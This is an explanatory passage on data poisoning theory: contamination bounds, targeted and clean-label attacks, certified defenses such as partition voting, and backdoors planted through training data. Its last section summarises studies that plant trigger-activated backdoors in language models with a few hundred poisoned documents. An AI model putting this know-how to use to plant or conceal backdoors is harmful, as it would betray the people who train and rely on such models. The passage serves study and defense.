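Suppose classifier A has a measured error of 8% and classifier B has one of 10%, on the same test set with ε = 5%. B's clean risk is between 5.3% and 10.5%, which overlaps with A's interval. Subtracting the identity for B from the identity for A gives the difference directly:

R(A) − R(B) = {[R̃(A) − R̃(B)] − ε[R_H(A) − R_H(B)]} / (1−ε).

The second bracket can be anything from −1 to 1, so A's clean risk may be as much as 7.4 points lower than B's or 3.2 points higher, and we can't tell from this test which is better. In the mixture model, the measured order is guaranteed to be right only if the measured gap exceeds ε. Where wrong labels have replaced correct ones, the gap must exceed 2ε, because correcting one label can turn a correct prediction by A into an error and an error by B into a correct prediction. Random flips at a uniform rate are an exception,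 since they preserve the order.

A user with no estimate of ε can instead report the range of ε for which the conclusion holds. Here it holds for any ε below 2% in the mixture model and below 1% with replaced labels.

An audit can often determine which of two classifiers is more accurate by relabelling only a few test examples, because a wrong label affects the comparison only where the classifiers disagree. Suppose they give different answers on 400 of 10,000 test examples, with A marked right on 300 and B on 100. Relabelling those 400 is enough, and B overtakes A only if label changes from A's answer to B's outnumber the reverse changes by more than 100. As before, relabelling does not detect correctly labelled examples that someone chose to favour one classifier.

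### Label errors in benchmarks

Developers compare their models on public test sets called benchmarks, where the differences are often only a point or two. One of the two ImageNet relabellings that Guo used comes from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the images show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. At a 12% error rate, one model is guaranteed to be more accurate than another only if it scores more than 24 points higher.

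The actual changes were much smaller but still reordered models. EffNetV2 scored 87.07% and SigLIP2 85.82% with the original labels, but with the new labels they scored 88.23% and 88.43%. Part of the change comes from more lenient scoring, because a third of the images show objects from several categories and the new test accepts any of those categories.

Conventionally trained image models gained at most 1.2 points when scored against the new labels, while general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6. A likely reason is that models trained on ImageNet's own labels have learned some of its labeling mistakes, which the original test counted as correct.

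Benchmarks made of examples that earlier models failed have more label errors, for the reason seen in Guo's figures. In ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Much larger changes are possible in the worst case, but only if the errors systematically favour one model.

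Errors in test data can substantially reorder a leaderboard. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined benchmarks for systems that turn questions into database queries. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, where an earlier audit had found 32.3%, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. They then corrected 100 randomly chosen examples from the larger BIRD development set and retested 16 systems. Some systems moved by up to nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%.

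The choice of examples does not explain this, because before the corrections the ranking on the 100 examples closely matched the ranking on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. The correlation between the rankings on the 100 examples before and after the corrections was only 0.32. However, each of the 100 examples counts for a full point, so one or two corrections can change the order of closely matched systems.

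## What does the bound say about one group or one chosen input?

The contamination bound limits a classifier's average excess risk over all clean inputs, so a classifier can satisfy the bound and still be wrong about every member of a small group.

### One group

Suppose a group makes up a share q of the clean inputs. The overall excess risk is the average of the excess risks in the group and outside it, weighted by size. The Bayes rule f* picks the better label at every input, so no classifier can have a negative excess risk anywhere, and good results outside the group cannot offset losses inside it. The group's excess risk times q is therefore at most ε/(1−ε), which gives

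excess risk in the group ≤ ε/[(1−ε)q].

| Group's share of clean inputs, q | Limit for the group at ε = 1% | Limit for the group at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 10.5 points |
| 20% | 5.1 points | 26.3 points |
| 10% | 10.1 points | 52.6 points |
| 2% | 50.5 points | none |
| 0.5% | none | none |

"None" means the formula gives more than 100 points. At ε = 1%, this happens for every group smaller than 1.01% of clean inputs.

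Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the clean data and its clean labels are certain. Out of 100,000 training examples, about 99,000 are clean, and 495 of those belong to the group. If an attacker plants 496 examples from the group with the wrong label, most of the group's training examples are mislabeled, and a learner that fits the data misclassifies the whole group. The overall risk rises by 0.5 points, half of what the bound allows, and the attacker has enough planted examples left to do the same to a second group of that size. A clean test set of 1,000 examples would contain only about five members of each group, so the classifier's owner could easily miss the problem.

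The limit covers the worst case, in which every corrupt example falls in the group. If only a fraction h of them do, the limit becomes hε/[(1−ε)q]. If corruption is spread in proportion to group size, then h = q and every group has the ordinary limit of ε/(1−ε). A user who cares about one group can therefore gain a lot by auditing a random sample of its training examples, with the same cautions as for any audit.

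The division by q works only because f* is the best rule in every group at once, and the best classifier in a limited class may not be. Suppose the class contains two rules, and one group makes up 10% of clean inputs. Rule A classifies the whole group correctly and misclassifies 11% of everyone else, so its risk is 9.9%. Rule B misclassifies the whole group and classifies everyone else correctly, so its risk is 10%. An attacker needs to contaminate only about 0.1% of the data to make ERM choose B. The overall risk then rises by 0.1 percentage points, while the group's error rate goes from 0% to 100%. The same thing can happen when the input does not determine who belongs to the group.

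Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study a related quantity, the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive label 1. They extend the argument with the inputs u and v by having an adversary use malicious noise to hide the groups of two rare inputs as well as their labels. For some classes of rules, every learner then risks a gap that exceeds the best rule's by ε/[2(1−ε)q(1−q)], where q is the smaller group's share. At ε = 1% and q = 5%, the excess is 10.6 percentage points.

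Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that the adversary can widen the gap by ε/(2q), or 10 points here, while the learner returns the most accurate rule in its class. Checking accuracy would not reveal this harm, and more data would not repair it. However, two learners that they analyse keep the harm to the same order of magnitude.

### One input that the attacker knows in advance

For a single input, q can be practically zero, so the group limit no longer constrains the error. An attacker may care about only one input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can influence a bank's training data and wants the bank to approve one application.

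In this model, an adversary sees a randomly drawn clean sample and a fresh test example, then replaces up to a fraction ε of the sample. The learner's error is the probability that the adversary can make it misclassify that test example. If some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

#### Why the dimension matters

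Suppose that ten inputs each make up 2% of the clean data, that one input with a known label makes up the other 80%, and that the class contains every possible labeling of the ten, so its VC dimension is 10. The adversary knows which input the test will use and can corrupt ε = 1% of the training data. If the test input is one of the ten, the adversary uses that full 1% to flip half of the input's training labels. The learner then sees both labels equally often, whichever is true, and can only guess.

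The ten inputs are equally vulnerable, so the learner errs on half of the 20% of tests that fall on them. Its error, averaged over the possible labelings, is therefore 10%, which equals dε. An ordinary adversary must prepare one corrupted dataset for all tests, and its budget covers only one of the ten inputs. The dimension d appears in the targeted error because a targeted adversary can use the full budget again on each possible target. In the average bound, d affects only how much data the learner needs.

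The two results are compatible. Each corrupted dataset produces a classifier that is wrong about at most one of the ten inputs. That input makes up 2% of clean data, which is the 2ε limit for replacement. The 10% figure includes every input that the adversary could attack, using a different dataset for each.

To guarantee an error of order dε, Hanneke and colleagues split the n training examples into about 7εn parts, train a classifier on each part and take a majority vote. An adversary who replaces εn examples can alter at most one seventh of the parts. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the classifiers are wrong, so more than a third of them would have been wrong without the attack. Each classifier trained on about 1/(7ε) clean examples has an average error of order dε, so the probability of drawing an input that misleads more than a third of them is also of order dε.

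The constants are so large that the proof gives no useful guarantee at ε = 1%, where each part has only about 14 examples, too few to learn much about a class of dimension 10. The 10% is an order-of-magnitude estimate of what an attacker can do, and Hanneke and colleagues leave the exact constant open.

#### When no rule is perfect

Targeted attacks are much more powerful when labels are partly random. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee in this case is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors.

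The argument starts with a single input whose label is a biased coin toss. The learner sees many past tosses and has to predict one more. The adversary knows the result of that toss and can change 1% of the past ones. Suppose the learner answers 1 with probability 10% when 40% of the tosses it sees are 1, and with probability 90% when 60% are. Its probability of answering 1 then rises by 80 percentage points as the share of 1s rises by 20, so it must rise by at least 8 points over some 2-point range.

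The adversary picks a coin whose bias lies in the middle of that narrow range. It then lowers the observed share of 1s by one percentage point if the next toss is 1, and raises it by one point if the next toss is 0. This adds at least 3 points to the learner's error. A learner that changes its answer more gradually is less vulnerable, but it makes more mistakes without an attack. The best compromise adds about √ε to the error, ignoring constants. With d inputs, each gets 1/d of the data, so the adversary can change a fraction dε of the tosses for the input it targets, and the added error there becomes √(dε).

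A deterministic learner has to switch abruptly from one answer to the other. Suppose it predicts the majority among 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The number of 1s usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so an adversary who can change 100 tosses can almost always make the majority the wrong answer. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, whereas random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. A learner that always gives the same answer resists this attack, but it fails on a coin that nearly always lands the other way. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is some distribution on which it fails this way.

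Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a learner that picks a rule at random, favouring rules with fewer training errors. Its guarantee can hold even if the adversary knows the random numbers in advance.

| Adversary, with ε = 1% and d = 10 | Limit on the error or excess error |
|---|---|
| Mixture contamination, average over inputs | ε/(1−ε) = 1.0% |
| Replacement, average over inputs | 2ε = 2% |
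| Replacement with a known target, perfect rule in the class | of order dε = 10% |
| Replacement with a known target, no perfect rule | of order √(dε) = 32% |

More data does not remove the targeted errors. For every learner, Chornomaz and colleagues construct a fixed distribution on which an adversary can force excess error of order √(dε) at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Attacks that use only correct labels

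Larsen and colleagues showed that adding correctly labelled examples cannot raise ERM's average error above its usual guarantee. The added examples can still determine which inputs ERM gets wrong. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs between 0 and 1. Each rule in the class assigns label 1 to one interval and 0 to everything else, and the true label is 0 everywhere. The learner returns the longest interval that contains no training example, which is valid ERM because every training label is 0.

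With 1,000 evenly drawn examples, the longest gap is usually under 1% of the line, so the learner is wrong about fewer than 1% of inputs. Suppose an attacker wants an error at a point inside a gap of ordinary length, about 0.1%. The attacker can break up every longer gap with fewer than 1,000 extra examples, all correctly labelled 0. The learner then assigns label 1 to the target's gap, which is now the longest. This works for any input not already in the training data, so an attacker can cause an error at almost any point while the average error stays low or falls.

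A different ERM resists the attack completely. It returns the shortest interval that contains all examples labelled 1, or no interval if there are none. This interval always lies inside the true one, and adding correctly labelled examples can only extend it towards the true one. The same approach works for any class in which the overlap of two rules is also a rule in the class, such as axis-aligned rectangles. The learner assigns label 1 only where every rule that fits the data does.

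In *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, Johny (2026) calls a learner insertion-stable if adding correct examples can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong. For classes with the overlap property, the average error with n clean examples is below (21d + 34)/n, however many correct examples an adversary adds. Intervals have d = 2, so with 10,000 clean examples the average error is below 0.76%.

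Johny also reports Mehrotra's answer to a question that Larsen and colleagues left open. Mehrotra proved that for every VC dimension d ≥ 2, there are classes for which no learner can reach an average error of order d/n when the adversary sees the clean sample before adding to it, so ERM's extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable for those classes.

Blum and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers with two or more features and no restriction on the data, no learner can keep the share of inputs vulnerable to targeted attacks small. If a gap separates the two classes, learning becomes possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An SVM needs exponentially many examples even if the gap is wide and the attacker can add only one example.

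If the attacker can add at most t examples, any class of VC dimension d becomes learnable. Keeping the attackable share below τ takes about n = dt/τ training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and some classes need that many. For d = 10, t = 100 and τ = 1%, n is 100,000. The added examples are then a fraction t/n = τ/d of the data, so the attackable share is again about d times the corrupted fraction. In the worst case, requiring the attacker's examples to be correctly labeled does not improve that rate.

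A learner may also do better if it can decline to answer. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a stream of T inputs into which an adversary inserts examples. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, it gives a learner whose expected number of wrong answers and needless refusals is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million inputs, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the inputs.

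### A guarantee for one prediction

A certificate covers one particular prediction rather than an average. It is a proven lower limit on the number of training examples an attacker would have to change to alter that prediction.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates by splitting the data into parts, training one classifier on each part and taking a vote. They assign each example to a part using only the example itself (for images, the sum of the pixel values). If the assignment depended on the example's position in the file, one insertion could shift every later example into a different part. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, so the same part always produces the same classifier.

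Adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 620 to 380 for maize. Each change can move one vote from maize to the other crop, which narrows the lead of 240 by two. After 119 changes the vote is at worst 501 to 499, and maize still wins. One more change could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule might settle in favor of the other crop, so the certificate is 119 changes.

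Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and may affect two parts, so the certificate of 119 changes covers 59 replaced examples.

#### What it costs

More parts allow larger certificates, because k classifiers can withstand at most about k/2 changes, but they leave each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi tested three image datasets: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs). The table's last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

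| Data and attack | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood by half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any additions and removals | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any additions and removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions and removals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions and removals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions and removals | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
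| GTSRB, any additions and removals | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, any additions and removals | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier learns from about 50 images and is right 23% of the time, so the vote is rarely decisive. If the attacker can change only labels, the images can be trusted, so Levine and Feizi extract features from all of them without using the labels. Each part then needs only enough labels to fit a simple classifier on those features, which is why accuracy barely falls as the number of parts grows.

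*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proves larger certificates by splitting the data more finely and using each small part to train several classifiers. There may be little room for improvement beyond constant factors. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate prediction takes at least m clean examples, a dataset of n examples can withstand only on the order of n/m poisoned ones. Voting over parts reaches that order if it uses the most data-efficient learner.

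#### Certificates from noise

Another method, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the training data. In the version for label flips by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the prediction is the one that classifiers would most often give if each trained on a copy of the data with some labels flipped at random. An attacker who flips one label changes the odds for only that label in the noisy copies, so the vote can shift by only a limited amount. When the majority is clear, the user can calculate a number of flips that will not change the prediction.

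For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate the result of the vote exactly, without training the copies. In Levine and Feizi's comparison, this method withstands 175 flips for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, while their own withstands 392. Smoothing can also protect against small changes to the training images, but the certificates cover only tiny changes. Levine and Feizi cite a method by Weber and colleagues whose largest reported certificate covered a total change of two pixels across a dataset of about 13,000 MNIST digits.

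Another technique, taken from privacy research, adds noise during training to limit the influence of every example. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates for such training, including some for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the test input.

#### Looking inside the classifiers

A vote certificate assumes that one changed example can reverse any classifier, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many label flips each classifier can withstand and use this to find the fewest flips that would overturn the vote.

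One type of classifier on CIFAR-10 had a median of 219 certified flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, counting only images it classified correctly. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These figures show that many parts can be unnecessary, but ten are not necessarily always best, since Levine and Feizi reached 392 on CIFAR-10 with different classifiers.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all the data. For some CIFAR-10 test images, its answer stays correct when up to 1,000 labels (2%) are flipped, whereas Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 flips. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler type of model. For networks of ordinary width, it is an approximation that improves with width.

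#### How a certificate differs from a contamination bound

A contamination bound describes accuracy over a distribution, while a certificate describes the stability of one answer. A certificate of 119 changes means that if an attacker made at most that many changes before the user received the data, the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. The answer can still be wrong. A program that labels every pixel "other crop" is certified against any number of changes but misses all the maize. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answers are both correct and stable. They let the attacker use the full budget separately against each test input, as in targeted poisoning.

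The vote certificate also requires only that each change affects one part, wherever the data came from. The contamination bound requires clean examples drawn from G and, in its usual form, a universally consistent learner. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses the certificate's weaker requirement to extend the method to networks of linked items, such as documents that cite each other, where the examples are not independent. It assigns each link to a part using the features of the two items the link joins, and assumes the attacker cannot change those features.

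A certificate covers a fixed number of changes, while the contamination bound covers a fraction of the data. If 1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are corrupt, those 500 images far exceed the 9 additions or removals that half of the test images withstand. For a learner that meets its conditions, the contamination bound still limits the average loss to 1.0 point, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image.

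## Why can a few poisoned examples plant a backdoor while the bound still holds?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants through training data and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter. The attacker puts a small mark, such as a special character, in typical spam emails, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The trained filter handles unmarked email normally but lets marked spam through.

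A few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor without violating the contamination bound because the bound limits only the clean risk R, which depends only on inputs drawn from the clean distribution G. If clean emails never carry the mark, two filters that differ only on marked emails have the same R. The Bayes rule f* also gives no correct label for marked emails, because p(x) has no meaning for inputs that never occur under G.

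In the maize example, suppose that clean greenness readings lie between 0 and 1, and that an attacker can make an instrument report 9.99 over a chosen field. The attacker adds training examples with the reading 9.99 and the label "other crop". A classifier that learns this label will apply it to every pixel with a reading of 9.99, even in a field of maize. Its clean risk can still be 16%, the Bayes risk, so its accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

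### Why a consistent learner learns the backdoor

Suppose that the contaminating distribution H produces only triggered inputs, that G never produces any, and that ε stays fixed as the sample grows. Clean and corrupt examples then never compete for the same input. The Bayes rule of the mixture follows f* on clean inputs and H's majority label on triggered ones, so the excess risk on the mixture splits into two parts:

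R̃(f) − R̃* = (1−ε)[R(f) − R*] + ε[R_H(f) − R_H*],

where R_H* is the lowest possible risk on H. Neither bracket can be negative, which gives two limits:

- R(f) − R* ≤ [R̃(f) − R̃*]/(1−ε)
- R_H(f) − R_H* ≤ [R̃(f) − R̃*]/ε

A universally consistent learner brings R̃(f) − R̃* to zero. By the first limit, its clean excess risk also goes to zero, so the contamination bound holds easily. By the second limit, its risk on H goes to the minimum. If the attacker always uses the same label, that minimum is zero, so consistency guarantees that the learner acquires the backdoor and eventually gives the attacker's label to practically every triggered input.

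With ε = 5%, a classifier whose mixture risk is 0.1 percentage points above the minimum has a clean excess risk of at most 0.11 points and gives a label other than the attacker's on at most 2% of triggered inputs. If only a share w of H's examples contain the trigger, the divisor in the second limit is εw instead of ε, but the conclusion is the same.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, prove a version that allows clean and triggered inputs to overlap. In their model, the attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, shifts its input by a fixed trigger and changes its label to 0. Their risk measures how far the learned label probabilities are from the true ones. The risk on triggered inputs is at most the risk on the poisoned data divided by ρ, plus a term for the overlap.

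The overlap term depends on how often clean inputs lie far from their class average in the direction of the trigger. If clean data do not vary in some direction, as with a pixel that is always black, the term is zero and even a tiny trigger in that direction works. If the clean inputs in each class follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction, the best trigger lies in the direction where they vary least. For the backdoor to be learned as fast as a clean task, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of examples. A million examples require a trigger about 1.4 times as long as a thousand do.

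Empirical results agree with the theory. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers ordinary classifiers trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 96.7% and 100% of triggered inputs. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear SVM with 20% of its training data poisoned, while the contamination bound at that fraction is 25 points.

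#### Learners without room for a backdoor

A learner with a limited hypothesis class may be unable to fit both the clean data and the attacker's labels. Suppose a classifier can only choose a threshold and label every reading above it as maize. It cannot label a reading of 0.9 as maize and a reading of 9.99 as "other crop". With 5% of the data poisoned, ERM keeps the clean Bayes rule, which has a mixture risk of 20.2%. Raising the threshold above 9.99 would misclassify all the maize and increase the mixture risk to 41.8%.

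Manoj and Blum call the room for such additions memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data. The threshold class has no capacity for this attack, but a universally consistent learner must be able to fit the attack because the learner has to approach the Bayes rule of every mixture.

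### A fixed number of poisoned examples

Suppose the attacker adds 250 poisoned examples and stops, while the dataset keeps growing. The contamination fraction falls from 2.5% with 10,000 training examples to 0.025% with a million, so both ε and the contamination bound go to zero.

The guarantee that the learner acquires the backdoor also disappears, because the bound for triggered inputs divides the excess risk by ε. To guarantee that at least 90% of triggered inputs get the attacker's label, the excess risk on the mixture must be at most a tenth of ε. That is 0.25 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.0025 points with a million. A learner's excess risk often falls like 1/√n, whereas ε falls like 1/n, so the guarantee weakens as the sample grows. Consistency doesn't settle whether the learner acquires the backdoor, because it concerns one fixed distribution and this mixture changes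 with n. Wang and colleagues leave the case of a vanishing ρ open, and conjecture that the outcome depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

Nearest-neighbour voting shows how the outcome can change. Suppose that the number of voters, k, is √n and that nine in ten of the greenest clean pixels are maize. The nearest neighbours of a triggered reading of 9.99 are the poisoned examples, followed by the highest clean readings. The table compares the expected votes for "other crop", the attacker's label, with those for maize.

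| Training examples | Voters, k | Vote when 5% are poisoned | Vote when 250 are poisoned | Contamination bound for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 | 2.6 points |
| 90,000 | 300 | 300 to 0 | 255 to 45 | 0.28 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 0 | 325 to 675 | 0.025 points |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 0 | 1,225 to 8,775 | 0.00025 points |

If a fixed 5% of the training set is poisoned, the backdoor keeps working as the set grows, because k/n shrinks to zero and the poisoned examples eventually fill every place in the vote. With a fixed 250 poisoned examples, the backdoor fails once enough clean examples vote. If all the clean neighbours are maize, this happens when k passes 500, at about 250,000 training examples. If nine in ten are maize, k must reach 563, at about 317,000 examples.

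In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove that each poisoned example can change at most one of the neighbours' votes, so certificates like those of Levine and Feizi also cover nearest-neighbour voting.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives the opposite result. A single poisoned example at 9.99 is the closest example to every triggered input, so its label decides the prediction however many clean examples there are.

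That rule is not universally consistent, but the grid rule, which predicts the majority label in each cell, is, and it has the same weakness. Once the cells are small enough, the cell containing 9.99 holds only poisoned examples, and one is enough to determine its label. With a million training examples, 250 of them poisoned, the grid rule has the backdoor. √n-neighbour voting, which is also universally consistent, does not, because it lets distant clean examples influence the prediction at 9.99.

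#### Why the number can matter more than the share

Manoj and Blum prove that ERM can also be vulnerable to a fixed number of poisoned examples. They assume that some classifier in the class labels all clean data correctly, and that the class also contains one that agrees with it on clean data but gives the attacker's label on inputs with the trigger. This second classifier fits all the training data, so the classifier ERM picks must also fit every poisoned example, however small their share.

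The poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs, so the usual learning guarantees apply to them separately. To keep the share of triggered inputs that don't get the attacker's label below a, with probability 1−δ, the attacker needs on the order of [d + ln(1/δ)]/a poisoned examples, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10, a = 10% and δ = 5%, that is about 130, ignoring constants. The attacker needs the same number whether there are ten thousand clean examples or a billion.

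A learner that knows more about the clean data can sometimes detect the attack. Suppose a linear boundary separates the clean classes by a known margin and the trigger moves each input by no more than that margin. Manoj and Blum show that, with enough poisoned examples, no linear classifier with the same margin fits the whole training set, so a failure to fit is a sign of contamination.

### One poisoned example

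*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some learners. Earlier proofs of one-example attacks assumed an attacker who knew all the training data or its exact distribution. In this attack, the attacker needs only general facts, including the learning algorithm, the number of training examples and a limit R on the length of clean inputs (each input is a vector, or list of numbers).

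To attack a linear SVM, the attacker picks a random direction and adds one very long input in that direction to the training data, with the desired label. In a space with many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean input. Let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the random direction and any clean input, r the length of the poisoned input, and C the weight that the SVM puts on training errors.

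If the SVM did not fit the poisoned example with a full margin, that example would raise the score at its own input by Cr², while the n clean examples together could lower it by at most CnτRr. Once r is large enough for the difference to exceed 1, the example would have a full margin, which is a contradiction, so the trained SVM must fit it. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned input vector to any other input, choosing the multiple so that the increase in score outweighs the original score.

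The required length is roughly nτR, so it grows with the dataset. With 10,000 training examples and about 10,000 features, τ is around 0.05, and the poisoned input must be about 500 times as long as the longest clean input, which a simple check for extreme values would catch.

The attack is much harder to spot if the attacker knows a direction unused in clean data, such as a pixel that is always black. A length just above 1/√C is then enough for any n, and Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned and clean linear models make identical predictions on clean data.

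The proof for neural networks with ReLU activation also requires that the layers be wide and have no bias terms, that the weights stay close to their random starting values, and that the attacker know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned input. The required length again grows with n.

In experiments on real data, much shorter poisoned inputs worked. For CIFAR-10 and Spambase, a collection of email statistics, the poisoned input was no longer than the longest clean one. On CIFAR-10, though, the trigger that the attacker adds at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean input. The attack succeeded on every triggered test input in the classification tasks, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could detect the attack.

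They also derive a clean-data guarantee from the theorem of Wang and colleagues. If a share 1/n of the data is poisoned, the clean risk is at most n/(n−1) times the risk on the poisoned distribution, a factor of 1.00002 for 50,000 examples. This treats each example as a random draw that is poisoned with probability 1/n, so a sample of n examples contains at least one poisoned example only about 63% of the time.

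### Evidence from language models

The largest experiments tested language models, which generate text instead of assigning labels. The contamination bound does not cover these models, so the comparison with classifiers is only an analogy.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

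They measured success by how much perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

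In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and a short round of training on examples that answered German questions in English almost removed it.

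The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to plant the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples achieved a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. But at a fixed dataset size, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate.

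#### Replications and limits

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the threshold is far higher than Souly and colleagues found. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the runs are weak evidence about much larger datasets.

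Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analyse a classifier with one neuron and calculate how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share shrinks. The required strength grows as one over the square root of the share if the classifier is linear, but only as one over the fourth root if the neuron can adapt its features to the data. In both cases, clean accuracy changes very little, by an amount proportional to the square of the share.

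If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset becomes 20 times as large, these formulas imply that the trigger must be 4.5 times as strong for the linear classifier but only 2.1 times as strong for the adaptive one. Feature learning therefore reduces the disadvantage of a smaller poisoned share but does not remove it, whereas Souly and colleagues found almost no disadvantage.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted in the initial training data can survive later training on clean data, and that they persist more strongly in larger models.

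Poison without a trigger can fade during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted text shifted models' preferences between pairs of named entities on ordinary questions. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the shift, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15%. One possible reason is that clean training data affects how models answer ordinary questions but contains no examples of how to respond to a secret trigger.

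General damage to a language model also depends on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of random corruption and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. A fixed number of corrupt documents would therefore do less general damage as the training data grew, even if it were still enough to plant a backdoor.
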